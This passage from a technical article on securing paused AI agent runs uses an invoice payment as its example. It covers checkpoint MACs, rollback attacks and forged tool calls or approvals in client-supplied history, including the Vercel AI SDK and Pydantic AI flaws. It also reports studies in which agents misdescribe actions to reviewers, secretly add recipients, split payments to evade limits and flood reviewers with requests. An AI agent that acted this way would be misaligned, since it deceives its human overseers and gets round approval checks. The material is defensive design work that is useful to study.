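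### A protected envelope for the payment

The same protection works for a token in the client's hands and for a row in the company's database. The software puts the saved state in an envelope with the facts it needs to check, and computes a MAC over all of it. For the supplier's payment, the envelope could look like this:

| Field | Value on Friday | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | Reading old data under new rules |
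| Key identifier | `state-07` | Trying the wrong key after a rotation |
| Service | Accounts agent, production | Reuse in a test system or another service |
| Run and checkpoint number | Run 5531, checkpoint 12 | Substituting another run's state, or an older one |
| Created | Friday 17:00 | State with an impossible date |
| Expires | Monday 17:00 | Resuming after the deadline |
| Principal | The accounts application's login | Use by another caller |
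| Original request | Payment tool, with a digest of its arguments | Attaching the state to another request |
| Saved state | Payee, account, $4,800, invoice 1182, messages, plan, next step | Changes to the payment or the plan |
| Tag | HMAC of all the fields above | Changes to any field |

The tag has to cover the outer fields as well as the saved state. Otherwise, someone could move the expiry to next year without changing the payment. The software must also mark where each field ends. If it only joined the numbers, run 11 with checkpoint 2 and run 1 with checkpoint 12 would both become 112, and the same tag would be valid for both.

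An HMAC doesn't hide the saved state, so a client could still read the supplier's bank details. Authenticated encryption, which the MCP toolkit uses, hides the content and detects changes in one operation. Hiding the content is useful even with an honest client because, as Körbächer warns, client software may copy the token into logs or conversation records.

On Monday the software should check the envelope in this order:

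1. **Size.** It rejects anything above a fixed limit, so that a huge envelope can't exhaust the server's memory.
2. **Key.** It reads only the format version and the key identifier, and looks up the key in a short list. The envelope must not choose the algorithm, or an attacker could ask for a weak one.
3. **MAC.** It recomputes the tag over the bytes exactly as they arrived. The comparison should take the same time wherever the first difference lies, since the timing could otherwise help someone guess a valid tag.
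4. **Expiry.** It compares the dates with the server's own clock.
5. **Principal.** It checks the caller's identity, along with the service and the original request.
6. **Schema.** It reads the saved state as plain data and checks that each field has the right type and an allowed value.
7. **Objects.** Only now does it build the messages and tool calls that the agent will use.

Until the third step, an attacker could have written every byte, so the software should do as little as possible with them. This order would have kept forged checkpoints away from LangGraph's loader, provided the attacker didn't have the key. It would not have stopped attacks using the 2025 flaw, so the last two steps still matter. In that case, the application itself saved the hostile content and would have given it a valid tag.

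An expiry check can fail if the JSON reader accepts NaN ("not a number"), as some do, because every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Code that rejects an envelope only when the current time is past the expiry would therefore never reject one whose expiry is NaN. The MCP toolkit avoids this by accepting a token only when the current time is before the expiry. It also returns the same error message for every failure and writes the real reason to the server's log, so an attacker can't tell from the message which check failed.

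### Carrying the state or a reference to it

The server can keep the state and give the client only a reference to it, such as a long random number that identifies the record. Körbächer recommends having the client carry the state itself for small, short-lived tasks. A reference suits state that is large or sensitive, changes while the client is away, or already belongs in a database.

The supplier's payment meets several of these conditions, and a reference also makes the payment easier to cancel. If the company discovers on Sunday that the invoice is false, it can mark one record as cancelled. It can't recall a token that contains the state, so it would have to keep a list of cancelled tokens on the server, losing much of the benefit of storing nothing there. Enforcing single use also requires a server-side record.

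The disadvantage of using a reference is that every server that might receive the manager's answer must be able to reach the record. People with access to the store could also tamper with the record again, so it still needs its envelope. Knowing the reference should not be enough to resume the run. The Model Context Protocol release announcement suggests giving such references to the model, which passes them between tools as ordinary arguments. This is convenient, but anything the model sees may end up in a prompt or a log, so the server should check the caller's identity each time.

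### Why an old checkpoint still passes

Suppose the payment goes out on Monday at 09:01 and the agent saves checkpoint 13, which records the invoice as paid. Someone with access to the store then puts checkpoint 12 back. Its old tag still matches, so the agent sees the invoice as unpaid. The envelope expires at 17:00, but until then it passes every check described so far.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes this kind of rollback attack and distinguishes it from an ordinary replay, in which an attacker sends an old message to a recipient that may remember having seen it. After a rollback, the recipient's memory is also out of date. An administrator can cause the same problem, with no attacker involved, by restoring last night's backup.

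Old checkpoints are usually easy to find. Wu and colleagues report that LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit on how many they keep, while Hermes keeps at most 20 per project. Deleting old checkpoints after a run finishes leaves fewer to find, but someone may already have copied them.

*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's memory is rolled back to an earlier version. In the test scenario, a memory file first listed an outside company's code-review service as approved. A later version withdrew that approval for confidential code and listed an internal service instead. The researchers restored the older file and asked the agent to send a confidential patch to the currently authorized service. An unprotected agent sent it to the outside company in all ten trials. Agents with four of five existing defences also did so every time, and an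 agent with the fifth did so in seven trials. One of the four defences that failed every time signs each memory entry, which didn't prevent the rollback because the old entries had genuine signatures.

The test used one scenario and one model, and its designers were evaluating their own alternative. The defences also weren't built to detect old data. Still, the result follows from how they work, because any evidence of freshness stored with the state is rolled back with it.

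### Chains and counters

A *hash chain* makes it harder to change part of a saved history. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use one in LoopHarness, a safety layer for agents that run through many tasks unattended. Each entry e_j in the memory log has the tag

h_j = HMAC_k(j, e_j, h_{j−1}),

where j is its position and h_{j−1} is the previous entry's tag. If someone edits, removes or reorders an entry in the middle, the tags that follow no longer match. But if someone cuts off the last three entries, what remains is a valid, shorter chain. LoopHarness therefore also authenticates the length of the log at regular checkpoints, together with counters such as the number of risky actions so far. When it rolls back the memory, it restores only the log and leaves the counters at their current values.

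In a test of this memory guard with 200 simulated attacks, 96.0% succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it. The guard also restricts which entries the model may see again, so these results don't measure the effect of the chain alone. The guard's proof assumes that nobody can remove the newest checkpoint. An attacker who replaced the log and its checkpoints with a complete older set would leave no inconsistency, so something outside the store has to record which version is the latest.

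The simplest such record is a counter that can only go up. If it stands at 13, the software rejects checkpoint 12. However, Parno and colleagues showed that a plain counter can make a run unusable after a crash. If the software raises the counter from 12 to 13 and crashes before it saves checkpoint 13, every checkpoint in the store is too old and the run can never continue. Saving first and raising the counter afterwards avoids this, but leaves a period in which the software still accepts checkpoint 12.

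Memoir replaces the counter with a running digest, stored in a protected chip, of all the inputs a program has received. After a crash, the program may repeat the last step from the old state, but only with the same input, because any other input would give a different digest. The program must also be deterministic so that the repeated step gives the same result. Frequent updates would wear out the chips of the time, whose memory was expected to survive about 100,000 writes, or less than 28 hours at one write per second.

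Later systems moved the record to other machines. ROTE (2017) keeps counters in protected programs on a group of computers, so a restarted machine can get its latest counter value from the others. These programs run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the computer's operator can't read or alter. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman point out in *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025) that this protection covers a program only while it runs. When the power goes off, someone can replace its stored data with an older version, so their design recovers from other machines instead of from disk. *Rollbaccine* (2025) automatically copies disk writes to other machines, which protects existing applications without changes to their code.

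Jin and colleagues apply the idea to agents. Their system keeps a ledger of digests on separate protected machines. Before the agent plans, the system computes a digest of the agent's memory and tool descriptions and compares it with the latest entry. If they differ, the agent stops. In the rollback test, the system leaked nothing in ten trials. On coding tasks, it took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as the unprotected agent, after the researchers removed variation in the model's response time.

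A company can use the same method without special hardware if it keeps the record in a second database, with different administrators and passwords. When the accounts agent pauses, the software would:

1. save checkpoint 12 and mark it as pending;
2. change the second database's entry for run 5531 from checkpoint 11 to checkpoint 12, with its digest, on condition that the entry still says 11;
3. mark the checkpoint as current, and only then notify the manager.

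After a crash, the software compares the pending checkpoint with the entry. It finishes the third step if they match and discards the pending checkpoint if the entry is still 11. This needs only a few database operations per pause, which is negligible in a 64-hour wait. The protection fails if one person can change both databases, or if an administrator restores both from the same night's backup.

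The record protects the agent's state, but it doesn't stop every duplicate payment. In Jin and colleagues' published procedure, the agent calls its tools before it commits the new digest. If it crashes after paying but before the commit, the ledger will accept the state from before the payment, and the agent could pay again. Their digest also leaves out ordinary working files, so the invoice PDF needs its own digest inside the saved state.

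When an operator has a good reason to return a run to an earlier state, the software should save the old content as a new checkpoint with the next number instead of lowering the counter. It should not restore approvals used or permissions withdrawn since that state was saved. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, argues that a rollback must never give an agent more authority than it had before. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism, so there is little research on how to do this well.

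### Keys during a long wait

A MAC gives no protection against someone who holds its key, so the key should be kept in a secret store that is separate from the saved state's database, has its own access rules, and doesn't share the database's password.

Different purposes also need different keys. The agent's process has to hold the key for saved state because it writes the checkpoints. If the same key protected approval records, an attacker who took over that process could also approve the payment. Software can derive several keys from one main secret by combining it with labels such as "saved state" and "approval record", but each process should receive only the derived key it needs. The MCP toolkit also includes the server's name in each token, so that another service with the same secret will reject the token.

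Teams replace keys regularly, and a paused run may outlast the key that protected it. The MCP toolkit's documentation describes a rotation in three phases. First, every server starts accepting the new key but keeps writing with the old one. Then the servers write with the new key but still accept the old one. Finally, they drop the old key once everything written with it has expired. If the second phase ends on Saturday at noon and envelopes last 72 hours, the company has to accept the old key until Tuesday at noon. Dropping it on Sunday would block the supplier's payment.

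If someone has stolen the old key, the company has to stop accepting it immediately, even though many legitimate runs still depend on it. The company can recompute the digest of each waiting checkpoint and compare it with the checkpoint's entry in the second database. It can use the new key to protect the checkpoints that match and ask for approval again for the rest.

### Message history is input too

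Saved messages include the conversation, the model's tool calls, and the results that tools returned. *Trusted Message History*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents toolkit, warns that an agent trusts all of this. A forged result can mislead the model about what a tool found. In the toolkit's Python version, a forged tool call at the end of the history can run immediately, without a model call, and whoever forged it chooses the tool and the arguments.

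The guidance recommends building the history only from the application's own records, kept in storage that only the application can write to. If an application has to accept history from a caller, it can remove tool calls from the end of that history, but false results and misleading text elsewhere in it will still reach the model.

Removing unresolved tool calls from client-supplied history is easy to get wrong. Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-65975, a flaw in the agent framework Pydantic AI with a severity of 6.5. The framework removed these calls, but it identified the last message before it had finished cleaning the history. If cleaning removed that message, the one before it became the last without being inspected, and a tool call in it could run with the client's arguments. Tools that required approval did not run this way, but the forged call skipped the model's turn and so bypassed any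 safety check that a developer had attached to that turn. Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fix the flaw. The general remedy is to inspect the final list after all cleaning, immediately before the agent uses it. Client-supplied history can also carry forged approvals, as happened with Vercel's AI SDK.

A MAC on the history stops outsiders from adding messages, but the application itself may have saved something harmful. Jin and colleagues placed a hostile instruction in a software notice that the agent had to read. The instruction entered the saved state as a normal tool result and remained there in all ten trials with the unprotected agent. Their ledger would record such a state as genuine. But the ledger also keeps the order of changes, and they used it to return the protected agent to its last clean state in every trial, after an auditor had found where the instruction entered.

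LoopHarness stores a trust level with each memory entry to limit the damage earlier. Software may lower the level automatically, but raising it requires a signed authorization. Only a limited number of recent trusted entries go back to the model. Under this rule, a sentence in the supplier's invoice announcing new bank details would keep its low trust level over the weekend, and the agent could not treat it as company policy on Monday.

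## Tying the approval to the exact action

Suppose that on Monday the database contains only `approved: true` beside run 5531. This shows that someone approved something in the run, but not who approved it, which account the payment goes to, or how much it is for. If the run contains a second payment, or if the first payment's arguments have changed since Friday, the software can't check whether the approval covers the action it is about to take.

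The agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited kept approvals in much this form, as unsigned flags in the run's state. Which arguments then execute depends on where the runtime gets them. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments the thread holds when a bare "approve" arrives. Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, code that runs before the tool call can change arguments after earlier code has had them approved. The paper proposes that taking over the agent must not be enough to produce an approval, and that the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes.

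### What the approval record contains

To pass the second part of this test, the record has to fix seven things:

| Field | Value for the payment | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The manager's identifier | Someone without authority answers |
| Tool | `pay_invoice`, version 3 | Another function runs with the same arguments |
| Complete arguments | Payee, account, amount, currency, invoice | Someone changes the argument that the record omits |
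| Target resource | The company's operating account | The money leaves a different account |
| Run | 5531 | Another run uses the approval |
| Expiry | Monday 09:15 | Someone uses the approval weeks later |
| Permitted uses | 1 | The agent pays twice |

The tool, arguments and target describe the action, and the other fields set the conditions for carrying it out. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft rather than an adopted internet standard, separates the two in a similar way. Under the proposal, the reviewer signs a record that contains the action's digest, the conditions, a nonce, the service that should accept the approval, and a digest of the policy in force. If the company changes its payment rules after the manager approves, the old approval doesn't satisfy the new rules. The agent or person who proposed an action can't approve it.

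In Schrock's example, the record expires 15 minutes after the software creates it. A record created on Friday at 17:00 would expire long before the manager returned, so the software should create it when the manager opens the request on Monday. The paused run can have its own, longer deadline.

The record also needs protection against forgery. The manager's phone can sign it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without being able to produce one. A message authentication code (MAC) also works if the agent's process doesn't hold the key. But anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, so it can't prove to an outside auditor that the approval came from the manager rather than from the company's own server.

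### The canonical form of the payment

Under RFC 8785, the JSON standard mentioned earlier, software sorts the field names and removes unnecessary spaces, which gives this text for the payment:

```
{"arguments":{"account":"40718825","amount":"4800.00","currency":"USD","invoice":"1182","payee":"supplier-207"},"target":"operating-account","tool":"pay_invoice@3"}
```

The approval record stores the SHA-256 digest of this text. On Monday, before the software executes the call, it compares the call's digest with the stored one.

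| Difference between two versions of the call | Effect on the digest |
|---|---|
| Fields in another order, or extra spaces | None |
| `4,800` in one version and `4800.00` in the other | None, if the software first converts both to one format |
| The agent explains the payment in different words | None, because the explanation isn't part of the action |
| Another payee or account | Changes |
| $4,801 instead of $4,800 | Changes |
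| An argument that the tool doesn't define | The software rejects the call |

RFC 8785 isn't enough for the second row, because it leaves two text strings different even when they represent the same amount. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, also converts equivalent actions from different frameworks to one form. Kodathala and colleagues' software expands file paths to their full form, puts email addresses in lower case and splits shell commands into separate arguments. It allows only one amount per call, because a check that added up several amounts could miss a large payment offset by a negative one.

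Too much conversion is dangerous because different actions can end up with the same digest. Their software also shortens web addresses to the scheme, host, port and path, dropping anything after a question mark. That is safe if the tool also receives the shortened address. But if the tool received the full address and read the account number from the dropped part, an approval for one account would work for another.

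Toraman (2026), in *The NOA Action Digest*, another individual draft, points out that a digest of the arguments alone doesn't identify the organization or the particular attempt, and can stay the same when the agent retries. It also doesn't hide the payment, since someone who knows the supplier could try likely amounts until one produces the same digest. Toraman therefore includes a random nonce of at least 128 bits in the digest that other systems see.

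### The Vercel AI SDK case

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a flaw: it looked for approvals in the message history sent by the browser. In its usual chat setup, the server doesn't store the conversation, so the browser sends the whole history with each request, including earlier tool calls and the user's answers to approval requests.

Until June 2026, the server rebuilt approved calls from this history and executed them without further checks. According to the release note in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*, a client could invent a tool call with any arguments, mark it as approved, and have the server run it, even if the model had never proposed the call and no person had seen it. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.0-canary.170* records the same flaw in the version 7 line, where it also affected the toolkit's agent for long-running workflows.

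The fix added three checks before execution:

- **MAC.** If the developer has configured a secret key, the server computes a MAC for each approval request it issues and verifies it when the approval comes back.
- **Schema.** The server checks that the arguments fit the tool's current definition.
- **Policy.** The server applies the approval policy again. If the policy now forbids the call, the server blocks it even if the approval has a valid MAC.

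The MAC is optional, but the other two checks can't replace it. A forged payment of $4,800 to a stranger's account passes the schema check, and it passes the policy check because the forged history includes the required human approval. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* warns that without the MAC key, a client can still bypass the human decision in this way.

In July, a further release repaired how the toolkit prepared data for the MAC. As NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36* explains, the code had joined the fields with line breaks, although a field could itself contain a line break. This caused the same ambiguity as joining run and checkpoint numbers without a separator. In this illustration, ⏎ stands for a line break:

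| Tool name | Call identifier | Joined text |
|---|---|---|
| `pay` | `17⏎urgent` | `pay⏎17⏎urgent` |
| `pay⏎17` | `urgent` | `pay⏎17⏎urgent` |

Both rows give the same MAC, so an approval for one would pass as an approval for the other. This flaw would have been harder to exploit than the June one, because the second name must also belong to a real tool. The repaired code writes the fields as JSON, which marks where each field ends and writes a line break inside a field as `\n`. The two pairs then become `["pay","17\nurgent"]` and `["pay\n17","urgent"]`. The code also adds a version label.

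Approvals already pending at the time of the upgrade had MACs in the old format. The new version still accepts these if no field contains a line break, so the fix doesn't invalidate ordinary pending approvals. However, replacing the secret key without an overlap period can cause the server to reject them. AI SDK lists this as a possible cause of *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*.

Even with a key, the MAC covers only the tool's name, the call identifier and the arguments, not the reviewer, the run, an expiry or the number of uses. The server also computes it before anyone answers, so a valid MAC shows that the server asked for approval, not that a person gave it. That may be acceptable in a chat where users approve their own agent's actions. In the accounts department, the person operating the client may not be the manager, so the server has to authenticate the manager and store the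 answer itself.

### When the same call has a different effect

An approval can match the tool call exactly and still allow something the reviewer didn't expect. Suppose `pay_invoice` took only a supplier number and an amount, and looked up the bank account when it ran. The call would have the same digest on Friday and Monday, but the money would go to whichever account the register listed on Monday. The software should look up the account before asking for approval and include it in the arguments. The tool should then pay that account without looking it up again.

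In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) measured this kind of gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one test, the user had approved the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves changes to a code repository. The repository contained a script that added every changed file to each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a file of notes that the approval wasn't meant to cover. There was no attacker, and in 8 of those 9 runs the agent issued the command exactly as approved. Wang had planted the script, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects.

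Wang also tried an approval token with a MAC over the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. In a replay of the recorded runs, the token stopped a second agent from using the first agent's approval. It made no significant difference to the commits, because all seven fields matched and only the effect was wrong.

To close this gap, the software has to work out an action's effect before running it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system, CXI, that does this differently for each kind of action. For a code change, it records the starting version, the files affected and their old and new contents. For a database command, it records the parsed statement, its parameters, the user's role and the data the command may change. CXI puts the digests of the action, its authorized effect and its permission to run into an *action manifest*.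 Just before execution, it uses up a permission that is valid only for that manifest. If any part of the action changes after the check, the manifest's digest also changes and CXI blocks the action.

In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro saw no unauthorized action get past CXI. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 others the software couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the effect had no authorization, and in 35 the authorized action ran but didn't solve the task. In a separate set of 192 cases, checking only the call's format let an unauthorized action through every time, while CXI let none through.

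These results depend on the rules CXI applies. In the tests, trusted code decided which effects were acceptable, so the results don't measure human review. An audit of the rules for 24 kinds of action, with 149 fields, found 18 problems, nine of them serious. Some rules didn't account for a field that could cause an effect. CXI also can't protect an action that reaches the outside world without passing through its checks. For a company whose agent only pays invoices, a payment tool with a fixed account number is much easier to check than arbitrary code.

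### What the reviewer sees

Binding the approval to the action doesn't help if the agent has misled the manager about what the action is. Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), to address both problems:

1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the tool call, puts it in canonical form and stores it.
2. The gateway creates an approval card from the stored call and shows it on the reviewer's phone.
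3. The reviewer approves, and the phone signs a message that includes the call's digest.
4. The gateway executes the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments when it returns, the gateway refuses.

In scripted tests, the researchers changed the arguments after approval, reused an old approval, stretched a standing approval to a new recipient, and redirected a file link. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only the run or session, and none succeeded against ASU.

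The card made a difference when the agent's description was false. In one example, a user asked the agent to email a report, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as reviewers. All 15 approved it after reading the agent's description but refused it after reading the card. Across all the examples, the models caught 30% of attacks when they read the description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests after reading the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by that text, the rate would be about 2%.

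The researchers simulated different kinds of reviewer and had no human participants. In attacks where the agent described a harmful action as the one the user had requested, a reviewer who carefully compared the display with the task approved 54% when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the card. For a reviewer who believed the agent's explanation, the card helped only when it left out that explanation, which reduced the approval rate from 54% to 5%. The card for the supplier's payment should therefore leave out the agent's explanation or hide it behind a button.

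The approval card should show the account, amount, payee and invoice number from the stored call, with every recipient in the title and any invisible characters marked. In the simulations, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The sample card for AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, shows a name that the merchant chose, but the approval applies to the merchant's identifier, so two merchants can look the same to the reviewer.

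A record of what the software displayed can help in a dispute. Schrock's design can include a digest of the displayed text in the signed record. This links the text to the approval, but doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that the manager understood it.

### Reviewing the consequence

An approval card can describe the next action accurately and still omit the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, file and recipient all look right, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to notice the problem.

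The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
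| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The last screen showed the exact words of the user's restriction and a description of the steps' combined effect, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. The description linked to the events it was based on, and the reviewer judged whether the effect was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the last screen was better than the event log. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the last screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Even with the exact arguments on screen, people approved more than two fifths of the unsafe requests,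 so an approval tied to the exact action can still be wrong.

For the supplier's payment, where the account number came from may matter more than the number itself. If the agent took it from an email rather than the supplier register, the card should show that.

Software can also block some of these actions before a person sees them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files come from which sources. In tests with two agents, it reduced runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. But the monitor needs complete records of what the agent did. When some records were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%.

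### When the reviewer edits the action

Suppose the manager changes the amount to $4,300 because the supplier has agreed to a discount. This is a new action with a new digest, so Friday's request no longer matches it. The software should check the edited call against the schema and policy, show it on a new card, and ask the manager to confirm it. The record should keep both versions so an auditor can see who chose the final amount.

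Automatic changes to arguments after approval need the same care. The AI SDK can convert arguments to another format before a tool uses them. If repeating the conversion would give a different value from the one approved, the SDK rejects the call.

If the payment needs approval from two managers and the second one edits it, the first manager's approval no longer applies. Schrock's design puts the same random identifier in every approval for one attempt, which prevents software from combining approvals from separate attempts. A reviewer who edits a payment can also become its proposer. A company that doesn't allow people to approve their own payments should send a payment with a changed payee or a higher amount to someone else for approval.

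### Approving a whole plan

On Friday the agent might instead propose a plan to check twelve invoices, pay those that match an order and email the suppliers. The manager could approve it once and avoid twelve separate requests. But the plan doesn't yet include the amounts, so its digest can't tie the approval to exact payments.

When the arguments are already known, the software can list the actions and compute a digest of the whole list. RFC 8785 sorts the fields of each action but keeps the order of the list, so swapping two steps changes the digest. For payments whose arguments aren't known yet, the manager can set limits, such as only suppliers in the register, at most $5,000 per payment and $20,000 in total. Any payment outside those limits, or any change to the plan, needs a separate approval.

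The total limit is necessary because an agent could split one large payment into several small ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting payments succeeded every time when the software only checked each payment separately, and never when it also limited the total. Their default policy requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. An accounts department would need a higher amount, but the count should still cover all of an agent's runs so that the agent can't avoid the limit by starting a new run.

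Limits on individual steps don't catch every problem with a plan. The auditor's report would pass these limits because the agent is allowed to create files and email the auditor. The plan also has to include the user's restriction on what the file may contain.

### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets the agent repeat similar actions without asking each time. For example, the manager might allow payments to this supplier's current account of up to $5,000, at most three times before the end of March. In ASU, the reviewer can let only the amount and free text vary, the amount up to a maximum and the text up to a length limit. The recipient, account, file path and web address must stay the same. The software also limits the number of uses and the total amount. An ASU standing approval applies to one tool in one session, so a monthly payment would need an approval that lasts beyond one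 session.

Broad rules are harder to judge. In one of Wang's tests, the user had allowed any command beginning with `npm run test`, which runs a project's automated tests. In all 20 runs, the command also read a file that the rule didn't cover under Wang's definition. In another test, a helper agent used the main agent's permission in 18 of 19 runs. Wang defines the scope of a permission more strictly than Claude Code does, so these results reflect both a weakness in the software and a disagreement about what the permission means. A company should decide in advance whether an approval for the accounts agent also covers the helpers it starts.

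A standing approval also lets one careless decision do more harm. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, offering a standing approval helped a reviewer who read the card but sometimes missed details. The success rate of attempts to change the recipient fell from 20% to zero, because the software required the original recipient and didn't prompt the reviewer again. For a reviewer who sometimes approved without reading, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one click also approved later actions.

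### More prompts, less attention

Stricter approvals could make people less careful if they lead to more requests than anyone will read. But how often the agent asks depends on the policy, not only on how strict each approval is. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, simulated reviewers completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task. Requests do increase when the agent changes an action after approval, or when a company replaces "always allow" with narrower permissions.

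Each request may also take longer to review. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision time was roughly twice as long with the screen organized around the consequence as with the short description, and the workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0. People also approved far fewer unsafe requests with that screen. But each session lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were unsafe, whereas a manager who sees one false invoice in a thousand may stop checking. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they cite earlier research in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought.

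Kodathala and colleagues simulated this kind of fatigue over sessions of ten tasks. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked for approval of every action and 62% when it never asked. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered this to 31%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded were actions that this policy no longer sent for approval. The best policy changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation can't determine how often a real company should ask.

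The number of approval requests also needs a limit. An agent that could keep asking without limit succeeded every time against a simulated reviewer. It still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials when it was restricted to one pending request at a time, with a rate limit and a lockout after three refusals.

The accounts agent can send the manager fewer requests without making approvals vague, by combining identical retries into one request and paying regular invoices under a narrow standing approval. The manager then has more time for requests that need attention, such as those with a new payee, a changed account number or an unusually large amount.

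## Updating what the agent believes before it continues

When the accounts agent resumes on Monday, the model receives the conversation as it stood on Friday at 17:00. One message contains a lookup result from the supplier register, which gives the supplier's account number as 40718825. If the supplier has since changed banks, that message is out of date, but its text is unchanged and its MAC still matches.

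The approved payment can bypass the model, but the model still writes the email to the supplier, answers the manager's questions, proposes later payments and makes a new plan if the old one fails. It relies on the restored conversation for all of this.

### Tool results that no longer match their source

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) studies tool results that stay in the model's context after their source has changed.

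The experiment measured this effect with 40 tasks in which an agent answered questions from a folder of documents. In each task, the agent read a false fact in a file, and the test software then immediately corrected the file. The agent's conversation still contained the false version, but the agent could get the right answer by rereading the file. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly under each way the software handled the change.

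| What the software did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Told the agent that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the old and new text before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Repaired the conversation itself | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed, so the errors came from the outdated text. A notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread the file and in 6 of the other 22.

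The last row shows the results for Concord, the system Liu and colleagues propose. Concord records which file and which lines each tool result came from, along with a digest of the file. When those lines change, it corrects the result in place if the change is small. Otherwise, it hides the old result from the model and makes the agent read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than making the agent view both versions. The tests covered only local files, and Concord noticed only changes made through one editing tool.

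Correcting the text in place would be risky for the supplier's payment. A new account number changes very little text, so it could count as a small change. Friday's lookup would then show the new account beside a proposal to pay the old one, as if the agent had copied the number wrongly. For any fact an approval depends on, the software should keep the old value with its date and add the new value next to it. It also has to deal with anything the agent wrote based on the old value, because Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions.

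### Changes that the model has to infer

Suppose an email arrives on Saturday saying that the supplier has merged with a competitor. The email doesn't mention bank accounts, but the saved account, company name and contact person may all be out of date.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such consequences. In one example, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The paper used 400 scenarios, with the old and new statements placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario had three questions. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, one assumed that it did, and one made a request that the model could answer well only if it took the new situation into account.

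Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the main comparison, answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, Gemini recognized the old one as outdated in 92% of cases if asked directly, but it challenged questions that assumed the old one was still true in only 30%. When it had to infer the change from a different fact, these figures fell to 69% and 14%. Both models date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

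The instruction that restarts a run can easily contain a false assumption. For example, "Payment approved, now tell the supplier the money is on its way to their account" contains one if the account no longer belongs to the supplier. The software should give the model the current facts before any instruction that depends on them.

Chao and colleagues also built CUPMEM, a memory system that deals with outdated memories as soon as new information arrives. It searches for older memories that the new information could affect, including those on related subjects. A model then decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On questions with a false assumption, the score rose from zero to 78% for changes to the same fact and 75% for inferred changes. CUPMEM did less well on ordinary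 requests that depended on the new situation, scoring 32% and 43%.

Just storing the new information helps much less. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that contained a false assumption, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases.

### Telling the model how long the run waited

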